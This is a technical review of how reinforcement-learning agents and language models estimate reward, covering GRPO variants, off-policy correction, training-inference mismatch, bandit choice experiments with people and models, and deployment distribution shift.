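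The main experiment trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a small model, on MATH with groups of 16 answers. SignBalance averaged 36.61 over eight benchmarks, against 34.24 for GRPO and 36.27 for DAPO, a variant that changes GRPO's clipping and sampling. Its gain over GRPO was largest on multiple-choice tests, where it scored 71.88 against 65.62 on SAT questions and 35.43 against 29.53 on AQuA, a set of algebra problems. It scored lower than GRPO on MATH-500, an open-answer test, with 53.6 against 56.6. With the larger Qwen2.5-3B-Base, on a different set of eight benchmarks, SignBalance averaged 43.78 and GRPO 42.80.

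These results are weak evidence that lucky guesses were the problem. The models trained on MATH, where Wang and colleagues count only 46 of the 7,399 questions as having listed options, and were tested on multiple-choice questions only after training. The SAT scores are all multiples of 1/64, which suggests that the six-point gap is about four questions. Wang and colleagues also reported the checkpoint of each small model with the highest average on the test benchmarks, which inflates all the scores somewhat and favours methods whose results fluctuate more.

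The paper's ablation also suggests a different explanation. A simpler version of the method gives correct answers an advantage of 1 and wrong answers −1, whatever the group's composition. It averaged 35.09, which is 0.85 above GRPO. The other 1.52 points of the gain came from restoring the balance between correct and wrong answers, which makes the penalty for wrong answers depend on the group again.

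Wang and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to answer factual questions with up to four web-style searches per question. Only the final answer earned a reward, so a model could make pointless searches and still get full credit. SignBalance averaged 37.80 over six tests, compared with 36.00 for Search-R1, the system whose training setup it followed. About 70% of this difference came from a single test, where SignBalance scored 35.20 and Search-R1 scored 27.58. Their scores were within 0.1 points on three of the other five tests.

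## Experiments in language-model training with data from an older or different policy

The group average in GRPO estimates the expected reward of the policy that generated the answers. The previous section assumed that this is also the policy being trained, but in practice the two usually differ a little, so the answers are off-policy data. Importance weights could in principle correct for this, but they have the same problem as in the 20-step task, and an answer can have thousands of steps.

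### Why the policies differ

A language model writes an answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, giving every possible next token a probability. Writing answers is slow, so developers use each batch of answers for several updates. In *Group Sequence Policy Optimization*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) split each batch into four parts and updated the model on each part in turn, so the answers in the fourth part came from a version of the model three updates old.

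Long answers cause a second difference. *Justifying Importance Sampling with Sliding Latest Policy Trajectories* (Tong, Li and Sheng, 2026) explains that a system that waits for every answer to finish leaves most of its hardware idle during the last few long ones. Many systems therefore interrupt unfinished answers, update the model and let the new version continue. The paper shows that importance weighting stays unbiased if each token's ratio uses the version that wrote it. But its argument doesn't address how the batch was chosen, and a system that trains on the first answers to finish gets too many short ones. *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Zhou and Lan, 2026) recommends choosing batches without regard to how the answers turn out.

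The third difference is in the software. Developers generate text with one program and compute updates with another, and the two give slightly different probabilities even with identical parameters. Computers round after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the result. *Score Centering Stabilizes Off-policy Reinforcement Learning* (Marek and Ryabinin, 2026) gives an example in a 4-bit number format, where (0.5 + 0.5) + 2 is 3 but 0.5 + (0.5 + 2) is 2. Developers often widen the gap by quantizing the generator, which means storing its numbers in fewer bits to save time and memory. The gap is also wider in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through a few of many subnetworks, because a rounding error can change the choice of subnetworks.

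Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs*, separate the software's share of a token's importance ratio from the share due to old parameters. Write $\pi$ for probabilities from the training program and $\mu$ for those from the generator. Then

$$\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}}{\mu_{\text{old}}} = \frac{\pi_{\text{old}}}{\mu_{\text{old}}} \times \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}}{\pi_{\text{old}}}.$$

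The first factor is the software mismatch and the second is the staleness.

### Weights for whole answers

An answer's importance weight is the product of its tokens' ratios. For an answer of 1,000 tokens, the weight is about 21,000 if every ratio is 1.01 and about 0.00004 if every ratio is 0.99.

Real ratios vary from token to token and partly cancel. Suppose their logarithms are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation $s$. The average squared weight of an answer with $n$ tokens is then $e^{ns^2}$. For 1,000 tokens and a typical deviation of 1% ($s = 0.01$), this is 1.1, so weighting loses little information. For a deviation of 10% ($s = 0.1$), it is about 22,000, so 22,000 old answers carry about as much information as one new one.

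Li and colleagues measured the mismatch without any staleness, using a small model with an 8-bit generator. On long answers (at most 377 tokens in their setup), the differences in log probability added up to 8.9, which is a factor of about 7,300 in the probability of the whole answer.

### Cheaper weights and their biases

The usual alternative multiplies each token's contribution to the update by that token's own ratio. In their later paper, Zheng and colleagues justify this as a first-order approximation. If the ratios are $1+\delta_t$ with small $\delta_t$, their product is roughly $1 + \sum_t \delta_t$, and the gradient of this sum is the per-token update. If every ratio is 1.01, the approximation gives 1.10 for ten tokens, where the true product is 1.105, but 11 for 1,000 tokens, where the true product is about 21,000.

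Per-token ratios are biased because each one leaves out the rest of the answer. Suppose the old policy opened half its answers with a certain method, and the current policy opens 90% that way. The opening token gets a ratio of 1.8, but the tokens after it have ratios near 1, so training still weights the rest of those answers as it would under the old policy.

PPO adds clipping, which GRPO also uses. For a token with ratio $w$ and advantage $A$, the objective is

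$$\min\left(wA,\ \mathrm{clip}(w,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A\right),$$

where the clip function replaces a ratio outside the range by the nearest end of the range. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, a token with a positive advantage stops contributing to the update once its ratio exceeds 1.2, and one with a negative advantage stops once its ratio falls below 0.8. The update therefore leaves out the tokens that have already moved furthest in the intended direction. This keeps the policy close to the one that wrote the answers, but it doesn't limit every weight. A token with a negative advantage that has become five times as likely still counts five times.

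Truncation instead caps the ratio, often at 2, which introduces the bias described earlier for capped weights. A stricter variant, masking, drops tokens with extreme ratios. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes a tighter cap for high-confidence tokens. On three mixture-of-experts models, this method had the best average over five benchmarks among the methods compared, and it introduced less bias on low-confidence tokens than ordinary truncation.

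Zheng and colleagues' Group Sequence Policy Optimization (GSPO) returns to whole answers but takes the $n$-th root of the weight, where $n$ is the number of tokens:

$$s = \left(\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(\text{answer})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(\text{answer})}\right)^{1/n}.$$

After GSPO's length normalization, a whole-answer weight of 21,000 over 1,000 tokens becomes 1.01. GSPO then clips whole answers, with limits of 0.9997 and 1.0004 in the paper's experiments. These limits correspond to whole-answer weights of 0.74 and 1.49 for 1,000 tokens, and 0.05 and 55 for 10,000 tokens, so the rule allows much larger changes in long answers.

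GSPO hardly reweights anything because its ratios are so close to 1. *VESPO* (2026) notes that the length normalization biases the estimate and that GSPO-style methods still need clipping. In a preliminary test on a 30-billion-parameter model, *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) compared GSPO with and without this reweighting, and the reward curves mostly overlapped. GSPO's benefit therefore seems to come from leaving out certain answers.

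The GSPO paper also argues that a per-token ratio can't correct anything, because training sees only one sample from each next-token distribution. This is too strong, because an importance-weighted estimate is unbiased even with a single sample, and averaging over a batch reduces the noise, as Tong and colleagues point out. The better objection is that per-token ratios ignore the rest of the answer. *Rethinking Importance Sampling in LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) describes a choice between a biased per-token ratio with low variance and an unbiased whole-answer weight with high variance, and counts GSPO's ratio as biased too.

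### How a small bias grows

Marek and Ryabinin explain why a mismatch of a percent or so per token between the trainer and the generator can ruin a training run. Suppose a model chooses between two words, A and B. The trainer gives each a probability of 50%, but rounding makes the generator pick A 51% of the time. Every answer earns a reward of 1, so there is nothing to learn. Each update still makes the chosen word more likely, and since the generator picks A slightly more often, A's probability rises on average. The trainer then copies its new parameters to the generator, which again picks A a little too often, and the next update raises A's probability further.

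In general, let $s$ be a token's score, the parameter change that would make it more likely. For tokens that come from the generator's distribution $q$, the average update at a given point in an answer is

$$\mathbb{E}_q[R\,s] = \mathbb{E}_q[R]\,\mathbb{E}_q[s] + \mathrm{Cov}_q(R, s).$$

The covariance reflects which tokens led to more reward. The first term, which Marek and Ryabinin call drift, doesn't depend on which tokens did. If the generator and the trainer match exactly, the average score and the drift are both zero.

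GRPO's baseline doesn't remove the drift. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, so the advantages for a question sum to zero. But partway through an answer, the expected advantage is usually positive after a good start and negative after a mistake. Marek and Ryabinin note that subtracting the exact expected reward at each point would cancel the drift. The drift is therefore partly due to GRPO's crude estimate of expected reward, which is a single number for the whole answer.

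The proposed remedy, score centering, subtracts the average score instead. It computes this average from the generator's 128 most likely tokens at each position and approximates the rest with the trainer's probabilities. This removes the drift without importance weights, but the covariance still comes from the generator's distribution, which matters when the generator is very out of date. *s$^3$* (2026), a system for training cooperating agents, accepts answers up to four updates old and combines masking with score centering.

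### Training runs with and without correction

Marek and Ryabinin trained Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base, a mixture-of-experts model, on mathematics questions for up to 800 steps, and quantized only the generator. With an 8-bit generator, training was stable even without correction and reached 58% accuracy on the training questions. When they stored the generator's memory of earlier tokens in a 4-bit format, uncorrected training collapsed within 200 steps, and training with masking collapsed later. Score centering reached 52% in this setting and truncated weights reached 51%. In the harshest setting, score centering reached 30%, truncated weights 12%, and every other method less than 5%.

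They made the mismatch severe on purpose, because under a mild mismatch they couldn't tell the best methods apart in the runs they had the resources to do. They expect a mild mismatch to do the same damage over a longer run. Tests in which they added fixed random noise to the generator's parameters give some support for this. A smaller model with truncated weights trained stably at the lowest noise level, but collapsed around step 180 at the middle level and around step 40 at the highest. *Beyond Precision* (2026) likewise reports that truncation and masking sometimes only postpone the collapse.

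Li and colleagues tested software mismatch and staleness separately. They trained small Qwen3 models for 40 steps on Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle, using 64 questions per step and eight answers per question. They ran each setup three times. To test mismatch, they used a generator that was quantized to 8 bits but otherwise up to date. The generator for the staleness test ran at normal precision but kept its initial parameters throughout training, unless the method itself refreshed them. The table gives final accuracy on test puzzles, in percent.

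| Method | 0.6B, quantized generator | 0.6B, stale generator | 1.7B, stale generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 8.2 | 8.2 | 33.4 |
| Generator matches trainer | 46.5 | 46.5 | 57.6 |
| No correction | 26.4 | 0.2 | – |
| PPO clipping | 26.2 | 0.0 | – |
| Truncated weights | 43.2 | 20.9 | 0.5 |
| Score centering | 46.5 | 12.2 | 15.9 |
| Truncated weights and centering | 46.0 | 32.0 | – |
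| Truncated weights, generator refreshed | – | – | 36.6 |
| Li and colleagues' combined method | – | 31.7 | 51.9 |

The test had only 64 puzzles, with eight answers to each, so differences of a point or two mean little, but the large differences are clear. Correction nearly eliminated the damage from quantization, but no method fully made up for a stale generator. The larger model ended far below its starting accuracy with truncated weights alone.

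PPO's score of 0 under staleness conflicts with Marek and Ryabinin's results, in which PPO remained stable under staleness but collapsed under quantization. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to the policy in the ratio's denominator. Their PPO runs compared the current model with the trainer's version from just before each batch, so the ratio left out the lag accumulated since the generator's last refresh. If the clipped ratio had used the generator's parameters instead, it would have included that lag.

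Li and colleagues' method clips the part of the ratio that comes from staleness and centres the scores to deal with the software mismatch. It also refreshes the generator when the effective sample size of the per-token staleness ratios falls below half the batch. For the larger model with truncated weights, the effective sample size fell below this threshold at step 11, when training began to go wrong. The combined method needed one refresh in each of its three runs.

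Without the refresh, two of the three runs fell below their starting accuracy. The distance from a model trained on fresh answers still looked normal because Li and colleagues measured it on text written by the old model. The trained model had shifted towards tokens to which the old model gave a probability below 0.1%, and the old model's text hardly contained them. As with the rare rewarded action earlier, the problem could not be detected from the old data. On the trained model's own answers, these tokens accounted for about 90% of the measured shift, compared with at most 14% before the collapse.

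Larger experiments also suggest that fresh data help, but their results are harder to interpret. Zheng and colleagues trained a 30-billion-parameter model in runs that took hundreds of thousands of GPU hours in total. The plain policy gradient with per-token importance weights was the most stable method when they used each batch for one update. When they reused batches, they needed both clipping and routing replay, which makes the trainer send each token through the subnetworks chosen earlier. Routing replay keeps the importance weights steadier but also changes the policy that training optimizes. In the GSPO experiments, GSPO learned faster than GRPO even though it clipped about a hundred times as many tokens, so using more of the old data isn't necessarily better.

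### Errors in the estimates themselves

The final accuracies above are only indirect evidence about reward estimates and don't show how large the errors in those estimates were. Suppose the old policy answered a question correctly 30% of the time and the current one does so 40% of the time. The average reward in a group of old answers is about 0.3, so a correct answer gets an advantage of 0.7 instead of 0.6 and a wrong one gets −0.3 instead of −0.4. An experimenter could measure this error by estimating the current policy's success rate from the old answers, with each type of weight, and comparing the estimates with the success rate on new answers.

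Li and colleagues measured error in the update rather than in the expected reward. They took the difference between the corrected update and one computed from fresh answers, and compared it with the noise, measured as the difference between two independent fresh updates. For the smaller model with a stale generator, score centering's error grew to 2.5 times the noise by step 40, while the error with truncated weights stayed within the noise. Yet training with truncated weights ended at 20.9% accuracy, less than half the 46.5% reached with fresh answers. Either a bias too small to detect in a single batch accumulated over the run, or the weights made the updates too noisy.

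### Refitting the reward model

Where training relies on a reward model, that model's data also come from an older policy, because it learns from judges' comparisons of pairs of answers that the original model wrote. As training changes the policy, its answers look less and less like those pairs, and the scores become less accurate. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, refit the reward model to the same comparisons, but give more weight to pairs that the current policy would be likely to write. For a pair of answers $a$ and $b$ the weight is

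$$\frac{\pi_{\text{now}}(a)\,\pi_{\text{now}}(b)}{\pi_{\text{orig}}(a)\,\pi_{\text{orig}}(b)}.$$

Refitting the reward model with these weights requires no new answers or judgements. A reward model flexible enough to be accurate on every answer wouldn't need the weights, given enough data. A more limited one has to trade accuracy on some answers for accuracy on others, and the weights make it favour the answers the current policy tends to give. In a toy task with a very small reward network, refitting it twice led to a nearly optimal policy, while ordinary PPO stopped improving early.

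The price is variance. Ackermann and colleagues prove that with $N$ pairs and weights no larger than $W$, the refitted model's loss exceeds the best achievable loss by at most

$$4W\,\mathfrak{R}_N + WC\sqrt{\frac{2}{N}\ln\frac{2}{\delta}}$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$. Here $C$ is the largest possible loss on one pair and $\mathfrak{R}_N$ measures how easily the reward model can fit noise. To keep the second term constant, the number of pairs has to grow with $W^2$. A largest weight of 21,000 would require about 440 million times as many pairs as unweighted fitting.

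For language models, Ackermann and colleagues therefore raise each weight to the power 0.001, which turns 21,000 into 1.01. This removes nearly all the variance but also most of the correction, and the guarantee no longer applies. In their summarization experiments, they trained the policy in three stages of 100,000 samples and refitted the reward model between stages. The table shows the percentage of cases in which a separate, larger reward model preferred the policy's answer to a reference answer. Ordinary training used PPO, except for the largest model, where it used GRPO.

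| Task and model | Before reinforcement learning | Ordinary training | With refitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 17.8 | 62.9 | 73.6 |
| Summaries, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 31.6 | 80.5 | 89.6 |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 28.1 | 47.3 | 75.4 |
| Summaries, Pythia 6.9B | 27.5 | 64.9 | 79.8 |
| Chatbot, Pythia 1B | 12.5 | 21.3 | 24.5 |
| Chatbot, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 39.3 | 66.1 | 69.5 |

The first row averages three runs, with standard deviations of 2.7 points for PPO and 1.7 with refitting. The other rows are single runs, so the three-point gains on the chatbot task could be due to chance.

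Much of the gain on summaries may have come from updating the reference policy. Training penalizes the policy for moving far from this reference, which is normally the original model, but Ackermann and colleagues update it at each stage. In a single-run comparison with Pythia 1B, ordinary PPO won 59.6% of the time, PPO with the updated reference 67.5% and the full method 71.7%. About two thirds of the improvement therefore came without refitting the reward model. The remaining 4.2 points are no larger than the variation across the exponents they tried, whose win rates ranged from 70.0% to 74.4% in no clear order.

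The same larger reward model labelled the training pairs and judged the results, so the win rates measure how well the policy's outputs matched that model's preferences. A further test used GPT-4.1 nano for both labelling and judging and found a similar gain, from 57.0% to 70.4%. The reward estimates were checked directly in the toy task, where refitting made the reward model better at ranking actions that the current policy would take.

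## Choice experiments with people and language models

Psychologists have long used choice tasks to study how people learn the value of options from the payoffs they see. Researchers now give language models the same tasks, with past choices and payoffs listed in the prompt. The experimenter usually sees only the choices and must infer from them whether the learner misestimated expected reward.

### The hot stove effect

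Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, proposed that learning itself can make people and organisations seem to avoid risk, a behaviour usually explained by a trait such as a dislike of uncertainty. A learner that repeats what worked keeps trying an option after good luck but stops after bad luck, so it never finds out that the poor results were only bad luck. They called this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's cat, which sat on a hot stove lid once and afterwards avoided cold ones too. The theorem on adaptive sampling depends on the same asymmetry.

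For example, a learner that is indifferent to risk might have two options. The safe option always gives a reward of 0, while the gamble gives a reward drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 3.

1. The learner starts with an estimate $y = 0$ for the gamble and chooses it with probability $1/(1+e^{-y})$. That is 50% at $y=0$, 95% at $y=3$ and 5% at $y=-3$.
2. After each draw from the gamble, $y$ moves halfway towards the payoff.
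3. When the learner picks the safe option, it sees nothing of the gamble, and $y$ stays where it is.

When the estimate is $y$, the average wait until the next draw is $1+e^{-y}$ rounds. An estimate of 3 therefore lasts about one round before new data correct it, while an estimate of −3 lasts about 21 rounds. Just after a draw, estimates are too high as often as too low, but the low ones last longer.

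For a general step size $b$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the estimates just after a draw settle into a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance $v = b\sigma^2/(2-b)$. Averaging the wait over this distribution gives $1+e^{v/2}$ rounds per draw, so in the long run the learner chooses the gamble in a share

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{v/2}}$$

of rounds. Its estimate, averaged over all rounds, is $-v/(1+e^{-v/2})$.

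| Standard deviation | Step size | Share of rounds on the gamble | Average estimate (true value 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 46% | −0.18 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 18% | −2.45 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 44% | −0.26 |

The riskier the gamble, the more this learner undervalues it. In the middle row, the gamble would have to pay 1.5 more on average before the learner chose it half the time. Learning more slowly reduces the bias, because one bad draw then changes the estimate less. The bias would disappear if the learner saw the gamble's payoff in every round, including rounds when it played safe.

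Denrell, in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, proves that the bias remains even when learners sample a disappointing option less often rather than abandon it. He also shows that most Bayesian learners underestimate an option in this setting. Their posterior means can still be right on average, because a minority can overestimate the option by a larger amount.

### People choosing from experience

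*A Description–Experience Framework of the Psychology of Risk* describes the three main designs psychologists use to study such learning. With free sampling, a person draws from two options without gaining or losing anything, then makes one choice that counts. With partial feedback, every draw counts and the person sees only the chosen option's payoff, so the hot stove effect can occur. With full feedback, the person also sees what the other option would have paid.

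The best-known finding is that people give rare outcomes too much weight when they read the odds and too little when they learn from experience. Small samples explain part of this difference, because they often don't contain the rare outcome.

Experiments with full feedback over many rounds can measure how much misestimation remains after people have seen the rare outcome. Horowitz and Plonsky (2025), in *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns*, gave each of 110 people one of four tasks, each with 100 choices between two options. In two of the tasks, one option always paid 0 and the other was a gamble with a rare large payoff. They gave the same tasks to two small 2024 models, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash, with 40 runs per model for each task and prompt format. The table shows results for the format that listed the full history in every prompt. Its last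 two columns give the share of choices that agreed with each of two simple rules.

| Gamble | Who chose | Chose the gamble | Agreed with the higher average so far | Agreed with the better payoff last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, or −10 with probability 0.1 (mean −0.1) | People | 71% | 46% | 67% |
| | GPT-4o mini | 90% | 56% | 98% |
| | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 74% | 56% | 81% |
| −1, or 10 with probability 0.1 (mean 0.1) | People | 28% | 59% | 69% |
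| | GPT-4o mini | 33% | 52% | 76% |
| | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 16% | 52% | 93% |

The true difference between the options is tiny, so sampling error still matters after 100 rounds. The losing gamble looks profitable to anyone who has seen nine or fewer losses, which happens 45% of the time. A person who averaged every payoff correctly would often choose it, but not 71% of the time. People's choices in this task matched the averages they had experienced less than half the time, so most of the remaining error must come from how they weighed what they saw.

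People also seem to know more about rare events than their choices suggest. *Self‐truncated sampling produces more moderate covariation judgment and related decision* cites studies in which people overestimated how often rare events had occurred, and others in which they chose as if those events were rarer than they were. An experimenter who inferred people's frequency estimates from their choices alone would mistake overestimation for underestimation.

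Missing rare events does not explain every difference between choices based on described odds and choices based on experience. In *Of Black Swans and Tossed Coins*, Ludvig and Spetch (2011) used gambles with two equally likely outcomes. People who learned the odds from experience took more risks for gains than for losses, the reverse of the pattern with described odds. One possible cause is that people give extreme outcomes more weight. *Rare and extreme outcomes in risky choice* reports that this effect adds to the effect of neglecting rare outcomes and is considerably smaller.

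The two models in Horowitz and Plonsky's study reached similar totals to people using a cruder strategy. They mostly picked the option that would have paid more in the previous round, so a rare payoff strongly affected their next choice but had almost no effect on the one after that. People were least sensitive to a rare payoff three rounds after it occurred, then became more sensitive again for a while.

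### Language models that settle early

With partial feedback, a language model also has to decide what to try. *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?* (Krishnamurthy, Harris et al., 2024) was an early test of this with GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2. In the main task, the model had 100 presses to spread across five buttons. One button gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.6, and the others did so with probability 0.4. The table compares GPT-4's results under three of the prompts, with ten runs each, to those of two standard algorithms.

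| | Runs that never pressed the best button in the second half | Presses of a button with the highest average so far |
|---|---|---|
| Upper-confidence-bound method | 2% | 76% |
| Greedy rule | 48% | 100% |
| GPT-4, list of past results | 50% | 52% |
| GPT-4, averages supplied | 60% | 99% |
| GPT-4, averages, a hint to explore and step-by-step reasoning | 0% | 69% |

When GPT-4 was given the averages, it acted on them almost every time, but it still stopped choosing the best button about as often as before. Because the averages were correct, the cause must have been too little exploration. With the raw list, GPT-4 often stayed with a button that didn't have the highest average, so a wrong estimate or plain repetition may have contributed. The combination in the last row was the only one in the study to succeed, and when Krishnamurthy and colleagues replaced the averages with the raw list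 in longer runs, the failure rate rose from 3% to 12%.

In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) measured how many options a model tries. They gave Gemma 2 models of three sizes 50 presses on up to 20 buttons. With ten buttons, the two larger models tried 65% of them on average, and the smallest tried 40%. Without step-by-step reasoning, all three tried about 25%. With twenty buttons, the largest models tried only 45%. The smallest model mostly repeated whichever action was most common in the prompt, regardless of its reward, while the largest favoured the best of the few it had tried. When the experimenters made the models try every button once at the start, the largest performed nearly as well as the upper-confidence-bound method, so it could evidently use the results once it had them.

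Models released since then still settle on one option early in some tests. *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (2026) gave DeepSeek, Gemini 2.5 and GPT-4.1 100 choices between two options that paid equally often. People chose the first option 49% of the time, with a standard deviation of 18 points between individuals. With one setting, Gemini chose it 61% of the time on average, but the standard deviation between runs was 44 points, close to the largest possible, so most runs must have stuck almost entirely to one option. This did not reduce their expected reward, because the options were equal. In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026), models had 50 chances to delegate work to the better or worse of two other agents. Over 30 runs, they typically committed to one agent within a few rounds, and frequently to the worse one.

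The names of options can affect a model's choices more than their rewards do. Austin, Suleman and Cheung (2026), in *Semantic Bandits*, gave three models three options with average rewards of 75, 50 and 25. In one set of runs the rewards didn't vary, so a single try revealed an option's exact value. The table shows the reward lost when the models recommended clothes, on a scale from 0 (always choosing the best option) to 1 (always choosing the worst). The rank labels were "Highest", "Intermediate" and "Lowest".

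| Model | Random strings as labels | Correct rank labels | "Highest" and "Lowest" swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.16 | 0.01 | 0.90 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 0.47 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.22 |

With swapped labels, OLMo chose the worst option every time in all ten runs. The upper-confidence-bound method, which doesn't use labels, scored 0.15. Gemini resisted the rank labels but scored 0.56 when the labels were misleading descriptions of the clothes. All three models explored much more when the rewards were negative, even though the differences between options were the same. They seem to judge each reward relative to typical rewards, so a positive number can be enough to stop them from searching.

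No model here misestimated an option it had tried, because the prompt reported the exact average. The error concerned the untried options. A model shown that "Highest" pays 25 may reasonably estimate that "Lowest" pays less, but that estimate is wrong and comes from the label instead of the sample. The model may also have formed no estimate for "Lowest" and kept choosing the same option, which would produce the same choices.

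### Correct values that don't reach the choice

A model can also choose badly when it has enough data and doesn't need to explore. Hayes, Yax and Palminteri (2024), in *Relative Value Biases in Large Language Models*, presented GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 2 70B with eight slot machines in four fixed pairs. The machines' average payoffs ranged from \$15 to \$36 in steps of \$3, each with a standard deviation of \$1. In each of 30 runs, the models played five rounds with each pair, seeing both payoffs every time, and then chose between machines from different pairs.

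GPT-4 Turbo tended to prefer a machine that had been the better of its pair over a machine that paid \$3 more but came from another pair. Sampling error can't explain this, because the difference between two five-round averages has a typical error of only \$0.63. The bias grew when the history included how much more or less each machine had paid than its partner. In that condition, Llama chose a \$33 machine over an \$18 one in only 6 of 30 runs.

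The bias vanished when Hayes and colleagues asked the models to state how many dollars they expected from each machine before choosing. The correct estimates were available from the prompt, but the models didn't use them unless asked. Asking them to rate their feelings about each machine from 1 to 7 didn't remove the bias, which also appeared in the ratings.

A larger follow-up, *Large Language Models are Biased Reinforcement Learners* (Hayes, Yax and Palminteri, 2024), covered five tasks and four models in 1,200 runs. One task included pairs of machines such as one that always paid \$28 and one that paid \$27 four times out of five and \$42 otherwise, for an average of \$30. In 58% of later choices, the models picked the machine that had usually paid more than its original partner. The share was 72% when the history compared payoffs explicitly. A learner that maximised expected reward would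 have picked such machines 50% of the time.

Hayes and colleagues also fitted a simple learning rule to the choices. The step size averaged 0.48 for payoffs that supported the model's last choice and 0.17 for payoffs that contradicted it. With those rates, a learner facing two identical options that each pay 1 half the time would come to value the one it keeps choosing at about 0.74 on average and the other at 0.26. Wrong estimates would then explain why the model commits early to one option. But a learner with accurate estimates and a tendency to repeat its choices could produce much the same data, so the fitted rates don't measure the value the model would give for an option if asked.

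### Separating estimation from exploration and action

Choosing the data for a model rules out poor exploration as a cause of its errors. Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, presented 20 models and 360 people with gambles, either with stated odds or as lists of 20 or 100 past payoffs. Overall, the choices of leading reasoning models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, correlated at 0.86 or more with those of an agent that maximises expected payoff, while those of conversational models correlated at below 0.5. Every leading model chose less like the maximiser when given lists of payoffs, and the drop was moderate for reasoning models and large for conversational ones. Since no model had to explore, the difference lies in how the models estimated or weighed the payoffs, although the frequencies in short lists also differ somewhat from the stated odds. The study used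 only three basic pairs of gambles. *Should You Use Your Large Language Model to Explore or Exploit?* (2025) also gave models a ready-made history and found that they picked good actions in small tasks but did worse in moderately large ones.

Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models*, measured exploration and the use of evidence in the same game. One of four buttons lights up red 90% of the time and the others 50%. The player presses buttons for 2 to 15 rounds, without reward, and then names the biased one. They calculated how often a perfect reasoner would identify the biased button from the player's own observations. The loss from poor sampling is the best possible player's success rate (67.8%) minus this figure, and the loss from poor inference is this figure minus the player's actual success rate.

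People succeeded about 61% of the time, as did the best model, GPT-5 mini. Across eight models, extended reasoning cut the inference loss by 10.9 percentage points and the sampling loss by only 3.0. Several reasoning models drew conclusions as well as people or better, but all 36 model conditions sampled worse than people. For these models, then, choosing what to observe is the more persistent weakness. Inference loss includes errors from wrong beliefs and from correct beliefs that the player failed to act on, and the game provides no way to separate them.

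A model's written working can show whether a poor choice came from a mistake in the working or from a failure to act on it. Schmied and colleagues told their largest model to calculate each button's upper-confidence-bound score, which favours buttons with few tries, and press the one with the highest score. It identified the right button 87% of the time. When its calculation was correct, it pressed that button in 21% of cases and the best of the buttons it had already tried in 58% (the paper's introduction gives 64%). In *Toward Efficient Exploration by Large Language Model Agents* (2025), a model kept a written record of wins and losses for five buttons. It updated the counts, but in many runs it still favoured the button with the most wins so far.

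The most direct test would be to ask the person or model for each option's expected payoff in every round, and compare the answer with both the data and the next choice. Asking can change the behaviour under study in people, and in models within a single conversation, as it did when Hayes and colleagues asked about dollars. But an experimenter can give two copies of a language model the same history and ask one for a choice and the other for an estimate, so that the question doesn't influence the choice.

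## What changes when deployment differs from training

An agent's reward estimates reflect the situations and actions in its training data. In deployment, it may meet those situations in different proportions or take actions that the data barely cover. This distribution shift can change how much reward a policy earns. It can also make the agent's estimates less accurate on average, even if each action still yields the same reward in a given situation.

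### Two parts of the gap

Write $\hat v$ for the estimate of a policy's value from training data, $v_{\text{train}}$ for its true value under training conditions and $v_{\text{dep}}$ for its true value in deployment. Then

$$\hat v - v_{\text{dep}} = (\hat v - v_{\text{train}}) + (v_{\text{train}} - v_{\text{dep}}).$$

The first bracket is the estimation error under training conditions, and the second is the true change in value.

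Suppose an online shop shows an offer that earns a reward of 1 from every returning customer and nothing from new ones. Returning customers made up 95% of visits in training but make up only half in deployment, so the expected reward per visit from always showing the offer falls from 0.95 to 0.5. If the agent estimated this reward at 0.97 in training, its estimate is 0.47 too high in deployment, with 0.02 due to estimation error and 0.45 due to the change in customers.

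A larger training sample would reduce the 0.02 error from limited sampling, but not the 0.45 error from the change in conditions. An analyst who knows only the estimated reward and the deployed result can't tell how much each error contributes to the gap. Separating them also requires the policy's expected reward under training conditions, which the analyst can estimate with new runs of the fixed policy under those conditions.

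### The same rewards and a larger bias

The shop's estimate was a single number. Many agents instead store an estimate for each situation and make new predictions as situations come up in deployment. If the situations with the worst estimates come up more often than they did in training, the average error grows.

For example, an agent chooses between two actions in two contexts, A and B. The actions have the same true value in both contexts, and rewards are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The agent has 190 training samples from A and 10 from B, split evenly between the actions in each context. In each context, it picks the action with the higher sample mean and uses that mean as its predicted reward. With $n$ samples of each action, the prediction is too high by $0.564/\sqrt{n}$ on average.

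| Where the agent makes its predictions | Average overestimation |
|---|---|
| Context A (95 samples of each action) | 0.058 |
| Context B (5 samples of each action) | 0.252 |
| Training mix, 95% A and 5% B | 0.068 |
| Deployment, half A and half B | 0.155 |

The overestimation more than doubles after launch, although each policy has the same value under both mixes. An analyst who checked the predictions against fresh data from the training mix would measure an error of 0.068 and might expect the same error after launch.

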